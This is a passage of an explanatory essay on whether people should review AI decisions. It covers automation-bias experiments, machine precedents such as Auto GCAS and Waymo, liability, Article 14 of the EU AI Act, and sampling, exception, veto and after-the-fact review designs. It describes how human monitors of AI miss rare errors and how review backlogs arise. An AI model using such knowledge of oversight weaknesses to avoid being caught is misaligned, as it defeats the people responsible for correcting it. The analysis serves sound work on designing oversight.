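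The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used much weaker AI than hospitals and companies use now. If the pattern still holds, the case against human review is now stronger, because AI now outperforms people at more tasks. But the experiments have the same two limits as the medical trials. Nearly all of them tested AI as an adviser, and most measured only average performance.

In experiments reported in early 2026, Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult, which had been set to give wrong answers to some of the puzzles. Compared with people working alone, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the effect but did not remove it.

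A more accurate AI can make its human reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI help with assessing job applications. Those with the more accurate AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. Experience with AI may help. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 people in nine countries on identifying aircraft and found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among those who knew more.

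A reviewer of very accurate AI also has to stay alert for something that almost never happens. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If an AI makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer checks 250 decisions a day, a mistake comes up about once every four working days.

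So the evidence supports the view that routine approval by a less capable person adds little and may do harm, but it doesn't show that this is true of all review. A reviewer who has different information from the AI, such as a doctor who can see the patient, might catch mistakes that rereading the same file would miss, and few of these experiments gave reviewers different information.

### How far the precedents carry over

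Most of the machines that took control did so because no person could have acted in time. The Air Force had to show only that Auto GCAS flies better than an unconscious pilot, not that it flies better than an alert one with a minute to spare. A diagnostic AI has to be compared with alert doctors who often have hours to decide, so a hospital can't use the success of automatic braking or Auto GCAS to decide whether to keep its human reviewers.

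Driverless taxis are a closer precedent, because human drivers have enough time for most of what driving requires. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, though that is too few miles to show much about deaths. An automatic system can therefore be given control for its steady attention and accuracy, even where speed isn't decisive.

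It also helps that researchers can count crashes. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Evidence that AI performs well will therefore tend to come first from the parts of a job that are easy to score. A hospital that removed its reviewers because of such scores could lose work that nobody had measured, such as noticing that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest.

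The earlier machines also had narrow tasks. Auto GCAS only rolls an aircraft upright and pulls up, which limits the ways it can go wrong. An AI that can diagnose any disease has no comparable limit. A narrow task makes the danger easier to contain, but it does not guarantee safety, as the MCAS crashes showed.

Health services have handled this by delegating small tasks, such as clearing normal X-rays or renewing existing prescriptions. The precedents apply fairly well to each task. But a hospital that keeps adding tasks could end up delegating most of its decisions without ever considering whether it should.

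F-16 pilots can interrupt an automatic recovery and patients cannot stop their implants, yet both groups accept automatic action, so acceptance has not required the ability to cancel. Cancelling may be more useful for slower decisions, because a doctor can withdraw a bad prescription days later, while nobody can undo a shock from an implant. But someone has to notice the mistake first, which is less likely without a reviewer.

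The precedents are weakest as a guide to what happens if the AI doesn't act. If an aircraft is about to hit a mountain, almost any action is better than none, but LeClair and colleagues refused to extend that reasoning to automation in general. When a hospital holds back an AI's diagnosis, a doctor usually makes the diagnosis instead. The precedents are a much stronger argument where no doctor is available, as with diabetic patients who would otherwise never have had an eye test, though in those places there may be no reviewer to remove.

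Finally, the argument assumes someone has shown that the machine prevents more deaths than it causes. Among the precedents, only defibrillators have fully met that standard, in randomised trials. A developer who cites these precedents for an AI should therefore have to provide the same kind of evidence, and a comparison of diagnostic accuracy falls well short of it.

### Cost and liability

As AI improves, preventing each harmful mistake takes more review time. If the AI makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer catches half of them, preventing one mistake takes 2,000 three-minute reviews, or 100 hours of work. If the AI improves to one mistake in 100,000, preventing one takes 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's working time. The mistake may be just as deadly as before, but a manager looking for savings will see that the reviewer almost never finds one.

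Courts can add to the pressure. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs had working radios either, but the court ruled that a whole industry could be careless. A hospital that ignored a clearly better AI might face the same argument.

Liability may also lead employers to keep human reviewers, even if the reviews achieve nothing. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A company that sells AI as advice can blame the person who accepted it, but may have to pay for the mistakes itself if it removes that person.

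Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 was written to remove that incentive. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and moves responsibility for how an authorised car drives from the person in the driving seat to the company behind the system. Such a law makes it easier to remove the person, but also gives the company a financial reason to find rare faults.

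### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also help these overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

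Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. The main exception is AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for police and border authorities.

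The article does not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, says the rules for the listed uses were delayed by 16 months and the oversight duties have not changed.

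One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so developers still lack an official standard for effective oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has gained time without fixing what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems.

Even once it applies, Article 14 will cover few of the machines that already overrule people. The Act excludes military systems. For cars and aircraft, it leaves the details to separate safety laws, whose drafters only have to take the Act's requirements into account. The original text included medical devices among the regulated products, so diagnostic AI is the most important of these cases for Article 14.

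A legal duty to oversee a system also can't make people good at overseeing it. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people generally could not do the checking the policies expected. He warned that such rules can make a flawed system look acceptable, and proposed that agencies first show evidence that their oversight works. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on it, even when the lender makes the formal decision.

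### Reviewing some decisions instead of all

An organisation that can't usefully check every decision does not have to choose between full review and none.

| Form of review | What a person examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By sample | A random share of decisions | Rare faults seldom appear in the sample |
| By exception | Cases the AI is unsure about, or that cross a set limit | Misses confident mistakes |
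| Veto period | Every decision, for a limited time before it takes effect | Busy reviewers let decisions through by default |
| After the fact | Bad outcomes, or records of past decisions | Comes too late if the harm is permanent |

Sampling is good for measuring common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If an AI handles 10 million cases a year and doctors re-examine a random 1%, they see 100,000. Mistakes that occur in 2 of every 1,000 cases would appear about 200 times, enough for a good estimate of the rate. A fault that harms one patient in 100,000 would appear about once on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

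Reviewers can find more mistakes with the same effort if they choose which cases to check. Suppose a second AI disagrees with the first in 1% of cases, and half the dangerous mistakes are among them. Doctors reviewing those 100,000 cases would see about 50 of the year's 100 dangerous mistakes, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. The benefit disappears if both systems make the same mistakes, so some of the cases should still be chosen at random.

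Review by exception is already common, and Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the promising forms of control. Waymo's cars, for example, can request guidance from a person in unclear situations. This works because a waiting car is usually fairly safe, but only if requests arrive at a manageable rate. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights at about the same time. The backlog delayed the answers, and stationary cars added to the congestion. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer, about 17 people can handle them, but if each car sends ten, the work requires about 167 people.

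A veto period suits decisions that can wait, such as a non-urgent prescription, while reviewing afterwards suits decisions that people can reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing systems so that as many actions as possible are reversible. Airlines do a similar review, using computers to search recordings of routine flights for unusual events, such as a very steep approach. Analysts then examine these events, so an airline can discover a problem before it causes an accident. An AI service could keep equally detailed records, but its operator would need to know what counts as unusual.

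Whichever form an organisation chooses, it can test the reviewers as well as the AI. Airport security software inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A hospital could plant wrong diagnoses among the ones its doctors check, with a safeguard to stop anyone acting on them. It would then know what share its reviewers catch, and could stop paying for review that catches hardly any. But people can only plant kinds of mistake they already know about, so the test can't measure how well reviewers would recognise a new kind.
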